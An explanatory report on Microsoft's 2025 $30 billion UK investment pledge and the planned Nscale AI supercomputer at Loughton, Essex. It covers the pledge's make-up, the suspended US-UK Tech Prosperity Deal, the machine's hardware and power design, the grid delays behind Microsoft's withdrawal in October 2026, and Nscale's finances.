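# Microsoft's $30 billion UK pledge of 2025 and the Nscale supercomputer at Loughton

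## What Microsoft and the other companies promised in September 2025

On 16 September 2025 Microsoft said that it would spend $30 billion (£22 billion) in the United Kingdom from 2025 through 2028. Part of the money was for the country's largest artificial intelligence (AI) supercomputer, in a data centre at Loughton in Essex, north-east of London. Nscale, a British company little more than a year old, was to build the machine with more than 23,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and Microsoft was to lease the computing capacity. The machine has not been built, and in October 2026 Microsoft confirmed that it had pulled out of Loughton, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026).

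Microsoft's pledge was the largest of several that technology companies timed to a state visit by President Donald Trump. The British government announced a combined total of £31 billion. Both that total and Microsoft's figure include ordinary running costs as well as money for new buildings and chips.

### The state visit and the Tech Prosperity Deal

Trump landed in Britain on the day of Microsoft's announcement, and American technology executives also came, as Nolan reported in *Big Tech companies pledge $42 billion in U.K. investments* (2025). Two days later, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding called the Technology Prosperity Deal (or Tech Prosperity Deal) at Chequers, the prime minister's country residence. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* covers AI, civil nuclear energy and quantum technologies, with shorter passages on 6G telecoms and research security.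 The nuclear part sets some firm targets, such as reviews of reactor designs within two years and full independence from Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. The AI part is looser, listing joint research programmes, the promotion of American and British AI exports, and closer work between the two governments' AI testing bodies.

The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations, so it does not require anyone to build a data centre, and it commits neither government to spend money. Under Section III, the Tech Prosperity Deal takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade agreement that the two countries reached in May 2025.

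The company pledges are not part of the memorandum. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, a briefing from the week of the signing, that they "do not form part of the deal itself". Press coverage often treated the two as one, and Nolan described the investments as part of a £31 billion Tech Prosperity Deal. Microsoft's $30 billion was a public statement of the company's own plans, so neither government could enforce it through the Deal, and a breakdown of the Deal would not cancel it.

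The British government, then under Prime Minister Keir Starmer, had its own reasons for presenting the pledges as one package. Its AI plan of January 2025, which Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained* quotes, set the goal of making Britain "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" and called for national champions at the frontier of the technology. The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, the press release of 16 September 2025 that announced the pledges, uses the phrase "AI maker" again to describe the installation of chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors. Most of the money was also American, but Nscale gave the package a British company.

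### Who Nscale is

Nscale is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips in data centres. Big cloud companies such as Microsoft run their own data centres but also lease from neoclouds when they want more capacity. According to The Next Web, a neocloud needs a great deal of capital, long contracts with customers who are sure to pay, and the ability to build faster than the big cloud companies. A data centre full of GPUs costs a great deal before it earns anything, so lenders look for an anchor tenant, a main customer whose contract makes the project worth financing. Microsoft was the anchor tenant at Loughton.

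Nscale grew out of cryptocurrency mining, which also involves running power-hungry computers in large buildings. Josh Payne and Nathan Townsend had founded its parent, Arkon Energy, which had mining and data centre sites in Ohio and Norway. Nscale separated from Arkon in 2024, with Payne as chief executive, and was registered as a British company on 29 May that year. Within eight months the government was calling it "one of our leading home-grown success stories". Computer Weekly questioned that description because four of the seven directors lived in the United States and most of the data centre capacity Nscale had built was in Norway.

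Loughton was already part of Nscale's plans before Microsoft's announcement. In January 2025 Nscale said that it would invest $2.5 billion in British data centres over three years and that it had bought the Essex site. In September it gained Microsoft, one of the most creditworthy companies in the world, as a customer there.

Nine days after the announcement, Nscale said it had raised $1.1 billion from investors including Nvidia. In March 2026 it raised another $2 billion and appointed Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, and Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Meta, to its board, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Raises $2B for AI Infrastructure Expansion With Nvidia, Jane Street Backing* (2026). By October 2026 it was preparing to list its shares in New York at a reported valuation of up to $35 billion. BNN Bloomberg reports that Nscale acknowledged in its filing for the listing that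 much of its committed revenue came from a few large customers, namely Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic.

### What the $30 billion consists of

Microsoft divided the $30 billion into two halves. The first is capital expenditure, or spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips, "to build out the UK's cloud and AI infrastructure". The second supports "ongoing operations" in Britain, including the 6,000 people the company already employed in research, game development, sales and data centre operations. Nolan gives slightly different figures, $15.5 billion and $15.1 billion. In June 2026 Hardman, Microsoft's chief executive for the UK and Ireland, repeated the even split in *Building the foundations of the UK's intelligence economy* (2026) and added that the operating half "includes skilling", meaning training people to use AI.

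The $30 billion pledge is about twice the amount meant for new building. The other half is also real spending, on salaries and running costs, and some of it would go on operating the new data centres. But Microsoft has worked in Britain for more than four decades and would presumably have paid most of its 6,000 employees there through 2028 anyway.

The dates also inflate the figure slightly, because the four years began in January 2025, more than eight months before Microsoft made the pledge. If the company spread its spending evenly, it had already spent about $5 billion of the $30 billion by then. The true amount may well be lower, because construction spending tends to rise as projects get going, but the announcement doesn't break the total down by year.

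Microsoft's previous British pledge, *Our investment in AI infrastructure, skills and security* (2023), was made in November 2023 and promised £2.5 billion ($3.2 billion) over three years for AI data centres, with more than 20,000 advanced GPUs to arrive by 2026. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, compared the new pledge with that one in September 2025, and ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says UK ties are 'stronger than ever'* quotes him as saying, "Today we're doubling down on our investment". Because the 2023 sum was for infrastructure only, its proper counterpart is the $15 billion. That works out at about $3.75 billion a year against $1.1 billion, or three and a half times as much, whereas the headline totals differ by a factor of about nine.

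The two pledges may also overlap. The three-year pledge from 2023 ran until late 2026, well into the period of the second, and Microsoft's 2025 announcement did not say whether the new total included the remainder of the old one. The locations give some reason to think it did. The 2023 money was for sites in London and Wales, and in June 2026 Hardman credited the $30 billion with two data centres nearing completion in Acton, west London, and Newport, south Wales.

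Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters in September 2025 that the company would be "good for every cent of this investment". He also said that Microsoft had already bought, or had contracts for, the electricity its new data centres would need. But Loughton had no usable grid connection, which is separate from a contract for electricity and gives a site the physical link and agreed right to draw a given amount of power.

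### The other pledges and their sum

The government's press release put an amount on seven pledges.

| Company | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | 2025 through 2028; half capital expenditure, half operations |
| Google | £5 billion | Two years; capital expenditure, research and engineering |
| CoreWeave (US neocloud) | £1.5 billion | Data centre capacity and operations, including a site in Scotland |
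| Salesforce (business software) | £1.4 billion | Through 2030; tops up a $4 billion pledge of 2023 |
| AI Pathfinder (UK computing provider) | Over £1 billion | Initial investment, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock (asset manager) | £500 million | Data centres, with over £100 million for an expansion west of London |
| Scale AI (training data) | £39 million | Two years; a larger London headquarters |

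The government did not explain how it calculated its total of £31 billion. The seven amounts add up to about £31.4 billion, which is close enough to suggest that officials added them too. Microsoft accounts for 70% of that sum. In the press release's summary, the government attributes more than £31 billion to "American tech firms", but if it did add the seven amounts, its total includes AI Pathfinder, which is British. Without AI Pathfinder, the sum is about £30.4 billion.

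A more serious problem is that the pledges cover different kinds of spending. Without the half of Microsoft's pledge that is for operations, about £20 billion remains. That still includes research spending, because Google's £5 billion covers the work of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google (2025) also presented a new data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire as part of its pledge, but the building was already complete when Chancellor Rachel Reeves opened it on the day of the announcement. The pledges also run for different periods, from two years at Google to more than five at Salesforce. The £31 billion total therefore does not show how much new computing capacity Britain would get, or by when.

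The government's list gives no amounts for Nvidia and OpenAI, two of its most prominent names. Nvidia announced that it and its partners, including Nscale and CoreWeave, would invest "up to £11 billion" in British data centres with up to 120,000 GPUs (NVIDIA, 2025). According to ITPro's *UK to host largest European GPU cluster*, the £11 billion consisted of investment by Nscale and CoreWeave, including their orders for Nvidia's chips, although some coverage treated it as Nvidia's own contribution. Adding it to the £31 billion would therefore count some of the same money twice. Two days after its first announcement, too late for the government's list, Nvidia announced a separate $2.7 billion investment in Britain, aimed at AI start-ups, as GamesBeat's *Nvidia partners with Nscale on 300,000 GPU AI infrastructure project* reports.

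Nvidia wrote "up to 120,000" GPUs, but the government left out "up to" and wrote that Nvidia and its partners would "deploy 120,000 advanced GPUs". ITPro gave the end of 2026 as the date for all of them. That cannot have been right if the total included Loughton, because Nscale had said the chips there would be delivered in the first quarter of 2027.

### Nscale's 58,640 GPUs

Nscale's share of the 120,000 was "up to 58,640", which the government rounded to 60,000. The company's announcement, Nscale (2025), shows that the number has three parts, some much firmer than others.

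Microsoft's machine at Loughton accounted for 23,040 of the chips, and the two companies said they had "entered a commitment" for it. Another 4,600 were for Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, which rents computing time to AI developers. The remaining 31,000, more than half of the total, were for Stargate UK, a separate plan by OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale to run OpenAI's models on chips in Britain. OpenAI had not ordered any of these. It would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 in early 2026, meaning it would consider paying to use them, with "the potential to scale" to 31,000 but no date given for doing so.

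Nscale's plan would reach 58,640 GPUs only if OpenAI, which was considering 8,000, took nearly four times as many. Without Stargate UK, the plan came to 27,640 GPUs, 83% of them at Loughton. Microsoft and OpenAI together accounted for 92% of the full number. Both have since stepped back, OpenAI from Stargate UK earlier in 2026 and Microsoft from Loughton.

### What became of the Deal

The United States suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal within three months. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported that officials had confirmed the suspension by 16 December 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) reported that American officials objected to Britain's online safety rules, food safety restrictions and digital services tax. The tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social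 media services and online marketplaces earn from British users and raises around £800 million a year, most visibly from American companies.

The condition in Section III let Washington stop work without breaking any promise if it judged progress on the wider trade agreement too slow. A US statement in China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) cites that section. The British government replied that it looked forward to "resuming work on this partnership as quickly as possible", according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). The reports describe a pause, and none mentions the written notice required to end the Deal outright.

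Some work has restarted. In February 2026 Christy, writing for Reuters and citing the Financial Times, reported that officials had tentatively resumed talks on civil nuclear technology and a joint fusion summit. The day after that report, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said only that discussions continued "on resuming work", in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). The fusion summit took place in London in September 2026, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026), published for the occasion, announced a supercomputing partnership between British and American fusion laboratories and a joint statement on regulating fusion.

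The trade dispute is unresolved. In August 2026, under threat of a 100% tariff, Britain signalled that it might reconsider the digital services tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). In late October, Kirkwood still described the revival of the Deal as partial, with talks on the tax and online safety stalled (*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, 2026).

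In June 2026, when the suspended Deal had been only partly revived, Hardman repeated Microsoft's full $30 billion pledge and said that it would deliver the supercomputer at Loughton.

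## How the Loughton supercomputer was designed

The Loughton supercomputer was to be built from standard Nvidia equipment. Nscale said the 23,040 GPUs due in early 2027 would be GB300s, and that the site would start with 50 megawatts (MW) of "AI capacity" and could grow to 90 MW. The supercomputer would serve Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which rents out computing power and software over the internet.

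### Who would do what

Nscale was to build the data centre, install the chips and keep them running. Microsoft would lease the capacity and sell it to Azure customers. Nscale would have done most of the building work, although Microsoft wrote that its own investment would "enable us to build the country's largest supercomputer".

A month later, Nscale (2025) announced an expanded deal with Microsoft for about 200,000 GB300 GPUs at four sites, in collaboration with the computer maker Dell. Texas would get about 104,000 of them, Narvik in Norway 52,000, Loughton 23,000 (about 12% of the total) and Sines in Portugal 12,600.

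Nscale planned to open Loughton in stages. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* describes a combination of prefabricated units, which take months to deliver, and a permanent building, which takes two to three years. Nscale had bought Kontena, a supplier of prefabricated data centres, in 2024. Eastern Eye reports that a revised design for the building was 50% taller than the original, with 50% more space inside, and that council officers expected it to need more cooling and energy.

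### From one chip to a rack of 72

The GB300 combines two kinds of processor. The G stands for Grace, a general-purpose processor that prepares data and runs ordinary software, and the B stands for Blackwell Ultra, the GPU that does the heavy calculation. Nvidia mounts one Grace processor with two GPUs, and 23,040 is the number of GPUs.

Running an AI model mostly means multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Each Blackwell Ultra GPU has 640 small units, called Tensor Cores, that process a block of a grid in one instruction. The GPU is two pieces of silicon joined by a link fast enough for software to treat them as one chip. According to Nvidia, it has 288 gigabytes of its own memory, which it can read at 8 terabytes per second, and draws up to 1,400 watts. The H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, drew up to 700 watts.

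The largest models don't fit in one GPU's memory, so engineers split them across many GPUs, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. The GB300 NVL72 is a cabinet, or rack, built for this, with 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors. Lenovo lists 18 trays of processors and nine trays of switches in its version of the rack. The switches use an Nvidia connection called NVLink, which lets any GPU in the rack reach the memory of any other.

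Nvidia describes the rack of 72 GPUs as acting like "a single massive GPU", which is nearly right. Together the GPUs have about 20 terabytes of memory, enough to run a very large model inside one rack. But each GPU exchanges data over NVLink at 0.9 terabytes per second in each direction, about a ninth of the speed at which it reads its own memory. Programmers still have to allow for this difference when they divide the work among the GPUs.

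At 72 GPUs per rack, the 23,040 GPUs ordered for Loughton would fill exactly 320 racks. Neither company's announcement mentions racks, but the exact division suggests that the companies planned the order in whole racks.

Packing so many chips together creates a lot of heat. Lenovo rates the rack at 135 kilowatts, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia aims to solve AI's water consumption problems with direct-to-chip cooling* puts a typical data centre rack at around 20. Fans cannot move enough air through one cabinet to carry away 135 kilowatts. Liquid absorbs far more heat than the same volume of air, so pipes bring coolant to metal plates that sit directly on the chips. Lenovo's version of the rack removes 118 kilowatts by liquid and 18 by air, so the fans still remove nearly as much heat as a typical rack produces in total.

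### Joining the racks

Training a large model can take thousands of GPUs, far more than one rack holds. Each GPU works on its own share of the data and calculates how the model should change. The GPUs combine their results before the next step, so a slow network would leave them all idle.

Microsoft would probably have connected the racks as it did in its other GB300 installations. In its first large cluster, it gave each GPU a link of 800 gigabits per second to an InfiniBand network. That is 0.1 terabytes per second, a ninth of the NVLink speed inside the rack. The switches form a "fat tree", in which the GPUs connect to the lowest layer of switches and those connect to higher layers. Every layer has enough capacity for all the GPUs to send at full speed at once. The switches also add together some of the GPUs' results, which reduces the traffic.

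Storage usually has its own network, so that loading data doesn't slow communication between GPUs. Nvidia's 2025 reference design for the GB200, the generation before the GB300, has a separate storage network for this reason.

According to Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers*, a catalogue of the company's public statements about its machines, that first Microsoft cluster had 64 racks and 4,608 GPUs. Loughton would have had five times as many GPUs, or 23,040. It isn't clear from the announcements whether they would have formed one network or several smaller ones. Lockwood argues that joining more than about 10,000 GPUs takes an extra layer of switches, which is worth its cost only for training, and that Microsoft's standard Azure clusters do without it. A site meant for general Azure services might not have needed all its GPUs on one network.

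Training also strains the power supply, because thousands of GPUs start and stop work at the same moment. Nvidia put energy storage into the GB300's power units to absorb the swings in demand. It also describes a "burner" that keeps the GPUs drawing power when a job ends, then lowers the draw at a rate the grid can handle.

### Power for each GPU

Spread across 23,040 GPUs, 50 MW is about 2,170 watts per GPU, well above the 1,400 watts the chip itself can draw. Lenovo's figure of 135 kilowatts per rack comes to 1,875 watts per GPU. The 475 watts above the chip's maximum covers each GPU's share of the Grace processors, switches, network cards and other parts of the rack. That leaves about 300 watts per GPU for everything outside the racks, such as storage and the network between racks.

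Whether those 300 watts also had to cover the cooling plant depends on what Nscale meant by "AI capacity". The phrase suggests power for computing equipment alone. Lenovo's figure of 155 kilowatts for the rack's peak supports that reading, since 320 racks at that level would draw 49.6 MW, almost exactly the capacity announced. If so, the site would have needed more than 50 MW from the grid. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates a site's total demand by multiplying the power for computing hardware by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. For Loughton that gives 60 to 70 MW.

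Nscale's Texas site has about 240 MW for 104,000 of the same GPUs, or 2.3 kilowatts each, which is close to the Loughton figure. Computer Weekly's numbers for other Nscale sites vary more, from 1.6 kilowatts per GPU at Sines to 3.3 at Keflavik in Iceland, so the megawatt figures in such announcements are only a rough guide.

The same arithmetic suggests that an older GPU count for Loughton probably described the site after its expansion to 90 MW. Data Center Map's *Nscale Loughton*, a directory entry, lists a 50 MW site for up to 45,000 GB200 GPUs, nearly twice the number that Nscale later announced with Microsoft. But 50 MW would allow only 1.1 kilowatts per GPU, less than the chip alone can draw. Nvidia's reference design allows about 2.1 kilowatts per GB200 GPU, so 45,000 would need 94 MW. At the later plan's ratio of power to GPUs, 90 MW would have supported about 41,500 GB300 GPUs, so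 the full plan had hardly shrunk.

### Total computing speed

The usual measure of a computer's speed is the number of floating-point operations, or simple calculations on decimal numbers, that it can do each second. This rate depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. AI developers often train models with 8-bit numbers (FP8), which are less precise but quicker to process.

Nvidia lists the Blackwell Ultra GPU's peak "dense" performance in FP8 as 5 petaFLOPS, or 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. It also publishes a "sparse" figure, twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but most training cannot use that shortcut.

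Sparse and dense figures are easy to confuse. Nvidia lists 720 petaFLOPS for the rack. That is 10 per GPU, so it must be the sparse figure, although Nvidia labels the same number "without sparsity" on another page. Lockwood gives 360 petaFLOPS per rack for training, in line with Nvidia's figure for the chip.

With the dense figure, the estimate for Loughton runs as follows:

- 23,040 GPUs at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second make about 1.15 × 10²⁰, or 115 exaFLOPS.
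- Thirty days have about 2.6 million seconds, so the peak for a month is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.
- GPUs spend much of a training run waiting for data. If they achieve a third of their peak, a month yields about 10²⁶ operations.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). By that rule, 10²⁶ operations would train a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. This assumes that Microsoft joined all the GPUs in one network and used them for nothing else that month.

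Loughton could have trained a large model, but it would have been well short of the biggest projects. Epoch AI compares sites in "H100 equivalents", each equal to the peak speed of one H100. A Blackwell Ultra GPU is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in FP8, so Loughton would have had 57,600 units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million units within two years.

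### The "largest supercomputer"

Microsoft and Nscale called Loughton the largest supercomputer in the UK. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded research machine in Bristol, was still the country's fastest for AI in 2026, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) gives the machine 5,448 H100-generation GPUs and a power draw of under 5 MW. Loughton would have had about four times as many GPUs and ten times the power.

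McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give Isambard-AI's speed as 21 exaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, which would make Loughton, at 115, about five times as fast. That 21 matches the sparse figure for Isambard-AI's number of H100-generation chips. The dense equivalent is about 10.9 exaFLOPS, so Loughton would have been more than ten times as fast.

Loughton would have been Britain's largest AI machine by a wide margin, but much slower than Isambard-AI at traditional scientific computing. Simulations of weather or materials often need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up over many steps. The TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, uses a 64-bit test called Linpack. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* reports that Isambard-AI scored 216 petaFLOPS on this test and ranked 11th in the world. Its theoretical peak is over 250 petaFLOPS. Nvidia sharply reduced the 64-bit speed of its Blackwell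 Ultra GPUs in favour of AI work. The GPUs in a GB300 rack reach only 0.1 petaFLOPS at 64-bit, so all 320 racks at Loughton would have reached about 32, roughly an eighth of Isambard-AI's peak.

The Loughton supercomputer was small by world standards. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee led Epoch AI's power ranking in September 2026 with an estimated 946 MW of IT power. By November, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with 1,037 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity.

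| Site | Power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Under 5 MW | 5,448 |
| Loughton, as planned | 50 MW | 57,600 |
| Nscale's Texas site, as planned | About 240 MW | 260,000 |
| Colossus 2 | About 946 MW | 1.4 million (projection for 2026) |

Colossus 2 has about 19 times the power planned for Loughton and, if the projection was right, 24 times the computing capacity. Epoch AI's power estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4 or more, but an error of that size would still leave Colossus 2 far larger. Loughton would also have lagged behind the leading AI data centres when it opened. According to Epoch AI, the largest one in August 2024 already had 80,000 H100 equivalents.

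"Supercomputer" can describe both Isambard-AI and Loughton because both consist of thousands of processors on a fast network. Commercial machines have also qualified by the traditional measure, the TOP500 list, where Microsoft's Eagle, part of Azure, ranked third in November 2023.

Their purposes differ, however. Isambard-AI gives researchers anything from a single GPU to thousands at once for their own projects, with AI safety among its priorities. Loughton would have served Azure's paying customers. In its announcement, Microsoft named Barclays, the National Health Service and the Premier League among those it expected to need more capacity. Many Azure customers use finished products, such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and never handle a GPU. Their requests are small, separate jobs, which a data centre can spread over many racks without the racks having to work as one machine.

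The two projects also approached power in opposite ways. In 2023 the University of Bristol had up to 5 MW of power available, and the government asked its team to design the largest system that could run within that limit. At Loughton, Microsoft and Nscale announced the number of chips before the site had a usable grid connection.

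## Why Loughton stalled and Microsoft withdrew

When Nscale announced its plans for Loughton in January 2025, it hoped to open the data centre in the last quarter of 2026. The project was to support 500 construction jobs and up to 250 permanent ones, according to Baxtel's *Nscale*, an industry directory entry. The schedule slipped slightly in September 2025, when Nscale said that the chips for Microsoft would arrive in the first quarter of 2027. In March 2026 Computer Weekly still expected the site to go live in the last quarter of that year with 23,000 GB300s, although Nscale's schedule had them arriving the following quarter.

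### The scaffolding yard

That month the Guardian reported that the planned site of Britain's largest supercomputer was still a scaffolding yard. Nscale's publicity had shown a glass and concrete building on a tree-lined street. According to AInauten's *From press release … to scrap metal site*, which reproduces the opening of the Guardian's article, Nscale applied for planning permission after the newspaper inquired.

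The article accompanied a wider Guardian investigation of what the newspaper called "phantom investments" in British AI. According to the trade publication Capacity, the Guardian argued that some of the money companies had announced for data centres might not be new, and that some of the jobs were unaccounted for. The government's September 2025 list gives some support to the first point, since Google's £5 billion covered a data centre that was already complete.

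In March the site was still empty, although Nscale had owned the land for about fourteen months. Nscale planned to start with prefabricated units, so the site could still have opened in some form within a year. But the permanent building would not have been ready until 2028 or 2029, even if work had begun in March. Even if the electricity had arrived on time, Nscale would have struggled to house all 23,040 GPUs by early 2027.

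### How a site gets its power

The site's electricity supply was also late. Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* that it had been due by the end of 2026. So Nscale had a date to plan around when it made its announcements, but it depended on other companies to meet that date.

A developer in Loughton would normally apply for a connection to UK Power Networks, which owns the local cables and substations in London and much of the surrounding region. UK Power Networks gets its supply through large substations called grid supply points, which connect it to the national high-voltage network, owned in England and Wales by National Grid. If a new customer needs more power than the nearest grid supply point can spare, UK Power Networks has to take the request to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that plans the national system.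 NESO and National Grid then work out what new equipment is needed and when the customer can connect. A site with a suitable cable nearby can therefore still wait years for work several miles away.

Loughton's full 90 MW is about as much electricity as 290,000 average British homes use. A data centre also draws power day and night, including on the winter evenings when other demand peaks, and engineers have to size the network for those peaks.

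Engineers also have to allow for breakdowns. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a grid supply point has three transformers of 240 MW each. Engineers plan for one of them to fail, so the substation can safely supply 480 MW, not 720. If existing customers take 420 MW at the winter peak, 60 MW is left. That would cover the first 50 MW at Loughton but not the full 90. If another developer already holds a contract for the 60 MW, none is available for Loughton, even if that developer never builds.

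The remedy is to reinforce the network with more transformers and cables. Manufacturers can take years to deliver a large transformer, and in a built-up area new cables often have to run under roads or through tunnels. National Grid also has to switch off parts of the network to connect the new equipment, which it can do only when the rest can carry the load. If the reinforcement runs late, every project that depends on it is delayed.

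Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue", which suggests that the shortage was in shared grid equipment rather than the final cable to its site. It didn't name the substation or line at fault. The Greater London Authority put London's working data centres at about 1 GW (1,000 MW) in 2025 and found that connection data suggested up to 10 GW by 2050. Loughton is just outside London, but its 90 MW would equal about 9% of the 2025 total.

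### The queue

Requests for power have grown far faster than the network. The capacity that large users had contracted to connect rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to figures from the energy regulator, Ofgem, cited by Ingham. Data centres accounted for at least 80 GW. Britain's homes and businesses together use less than 50 GW at the winter peak, so network companies have promised data centres far more power than anyone is likely to use.

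Holding a place in the queue has been cheap compared with building a data centre, so a developer who is unsure where to build has good reason to apply in several places. To discourage this, Ofgem proposed on 29 July 2026 that large data centre projects pay a fee of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. They would get the money back once the site had power and lose it if they left the queue early.

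For 90 MW at Loughton, the fee would be between £21 million and £64 million, or 1% to 3% of the £2 billion that Nscale planned to spend there. A company with a real project could probably afford that, while a speculator with a dozen applications might drop most of them. But the fee would only free capacity that the network already has or plans to build, and Ofgem's consultation did not close until 16 September, which was too late to keep Loughton on its original timetable.

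### From a delay to the 2030s

The Next Web reported in July that the site would not get a grid connection in time for its planned opening (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*). The report concluded that "Nscale's problem is not really Nscale's. It is Britain's" (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays*). Nscale did not create the grid queue, but it chose a site on the edge of London, where many other developers also wanted power, and announced an opening date that left no room for delay.

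In August Nscale was still trying to keep the project on track for 2027. Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* reported that delays to the 90 MW connection had forced Nscale to look for alternative sources of power. By mid-October, national grid officials had told Nscale that they did not expect a supply until the 2030s.

Nscale hasn't said which alternatives it is considering. Data centre developers who can't wait for the grid usually burn gas on site, in turbines or engines. Nscale plans on-site generation at its 2,250-acre campus in West Virginia, which SiliconANGLE says will also have a dedicated electrical grid. This would be much harder at Loughton, where a gas plant would be close to homes and would need its own pipeline capacity, planning consent and pollution permits. Nscale also mentioned "other expansion sites in the UK", so it may build elsewhere.

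### Microsoft leaves

The Telegraph broke the news of Microsoft's withdrawal on Sunday 18 October 2026. It reported that Microsoft had recently terminated its agreement for Loughton but did not say why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pulls out of UK data center deal with Nscale, Telegraph reports* (2026). Microsoft declined to comment that day. On Monday it confirmed the withdrawal, and a spokesperson said that "this decision relates to a single site" and that the company remained committed to its partnership with Nscale, BNN Bloomberg reported.

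Neither statement gives a reason, but many headlines did. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) and *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) both attribute the withdrawal to the power supply. This explanation is probably right. Microsoft had agreed to lease chips that would arrive in early 2027, but without another source of power they could not run until the 2030s. By then the GB300 would be several generations old, and Microsoft's $30 billion pledge would have ended in 2028. Nscale's response to a question about Microsoft also supports this explanation: "this unfortunate London-wide grid issue has no impact on our other contracts".

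Still, this is an inference from the timing. Microsoft may also have lost patience with the slow construction, or doubted that Nscale would find another source of power at an acceptable price. OpenAI was more open about why it paused Stargate UK in April. It blamed high energy costs and the regulatory environment, Reuters reported.

Loss of confidence in Nscale is a weaker explanation, because Microsoft has kept its other contracts with the company and added to them. A person familiar with the matter told AFP (via BNN Bloomberg) that Loughton was only a small portion of the two companies' agreements. Ingham values those agreements, which run until 2033, at $44 billion.

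### What Microsoft still rents from Nscale

The largest site in the October 2025 deal is in Texas. Microsoft is also a customer in Norway, where OpenAI dropped a plan to rent capacity at Narvik directly. Microsoft then agreed to take more capacity there, according to Telecomlive's *After UK exit, OpenAI scraps Norway expansion*.

*Microsoft to Rent Nscale AI Data Center Capacity in Portugal* (Horta e Costa, 2025) reported that the companies expected their first capacity at Sines, Portugal, by early 2026. Nscale has since agreed to install more than 66,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs there for Microsoft, nearly three times the number planned for Loughton. Data Centre Review reports that Nscale will put another €695 million into shared infrastructure and a 200 MW second building.

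The biggest plan is in West Virginia, where Microsoft may take up to 1.35 GW, or 27 times Loughton's initial 50 MW. In a March 2026 announcement carried by AAP, Nscale scheduled the first deliveries for late 2027. Dina and Data Centre Review call the agreement a letter of intent, which usually commits a customer to much less than a contract, although SiliconANGLE wrote that Microsoft had "commissioned" the capacity.

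Nscale has been late outside Britain too. Dina cites a Bloomberg report that its flagship site in Norway was six months behind schedule in October, with 6.4 of the planned 30 MW running. Power shortages around London can't explain that delay, so a grid connection alone might not have kept Loughton on schedule.

### Whether Nscale can pay for it

Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton, but it needs money to build there. Its plans to list in New York have forced it to publish its accounts. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) examines the registration statement that the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 18 September 2026. In the first half of the year, Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million, up from $10.4 million a year earlier. Its direct costs, excluding depreciation, were $189.6 million, or about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue.

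Early losses are normal for a neocloud, and Nscale has a very large order book. An amended filing of 12 November listed $105.8 billion in active and signed contracts, up from $103.4 billion at the end of August (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*), so the loss of Loughton did not visibly reduce the total. But only $6.4 billion of it, about 6%, came from active contracts. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* called the company "puny" for a neocloud with so large a backlog.

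Nscale has to borrow heavily to turn the rest into revenue. Its debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September. In September it also agreed more than $3 billion of financing that investors can convert into shares, including a $2 billion commitment from Nvidia. Nscale wrote in the November filing that it will need additional capital to fund its business.

Nscale would have to spend most of the new capital on data centres for Anthropic, whose contract is worth up to $44.6 billion. It needs at least another $30 billion to build them, and in September it had no committed financing for them. The share sale would have raised at most $3 billion.

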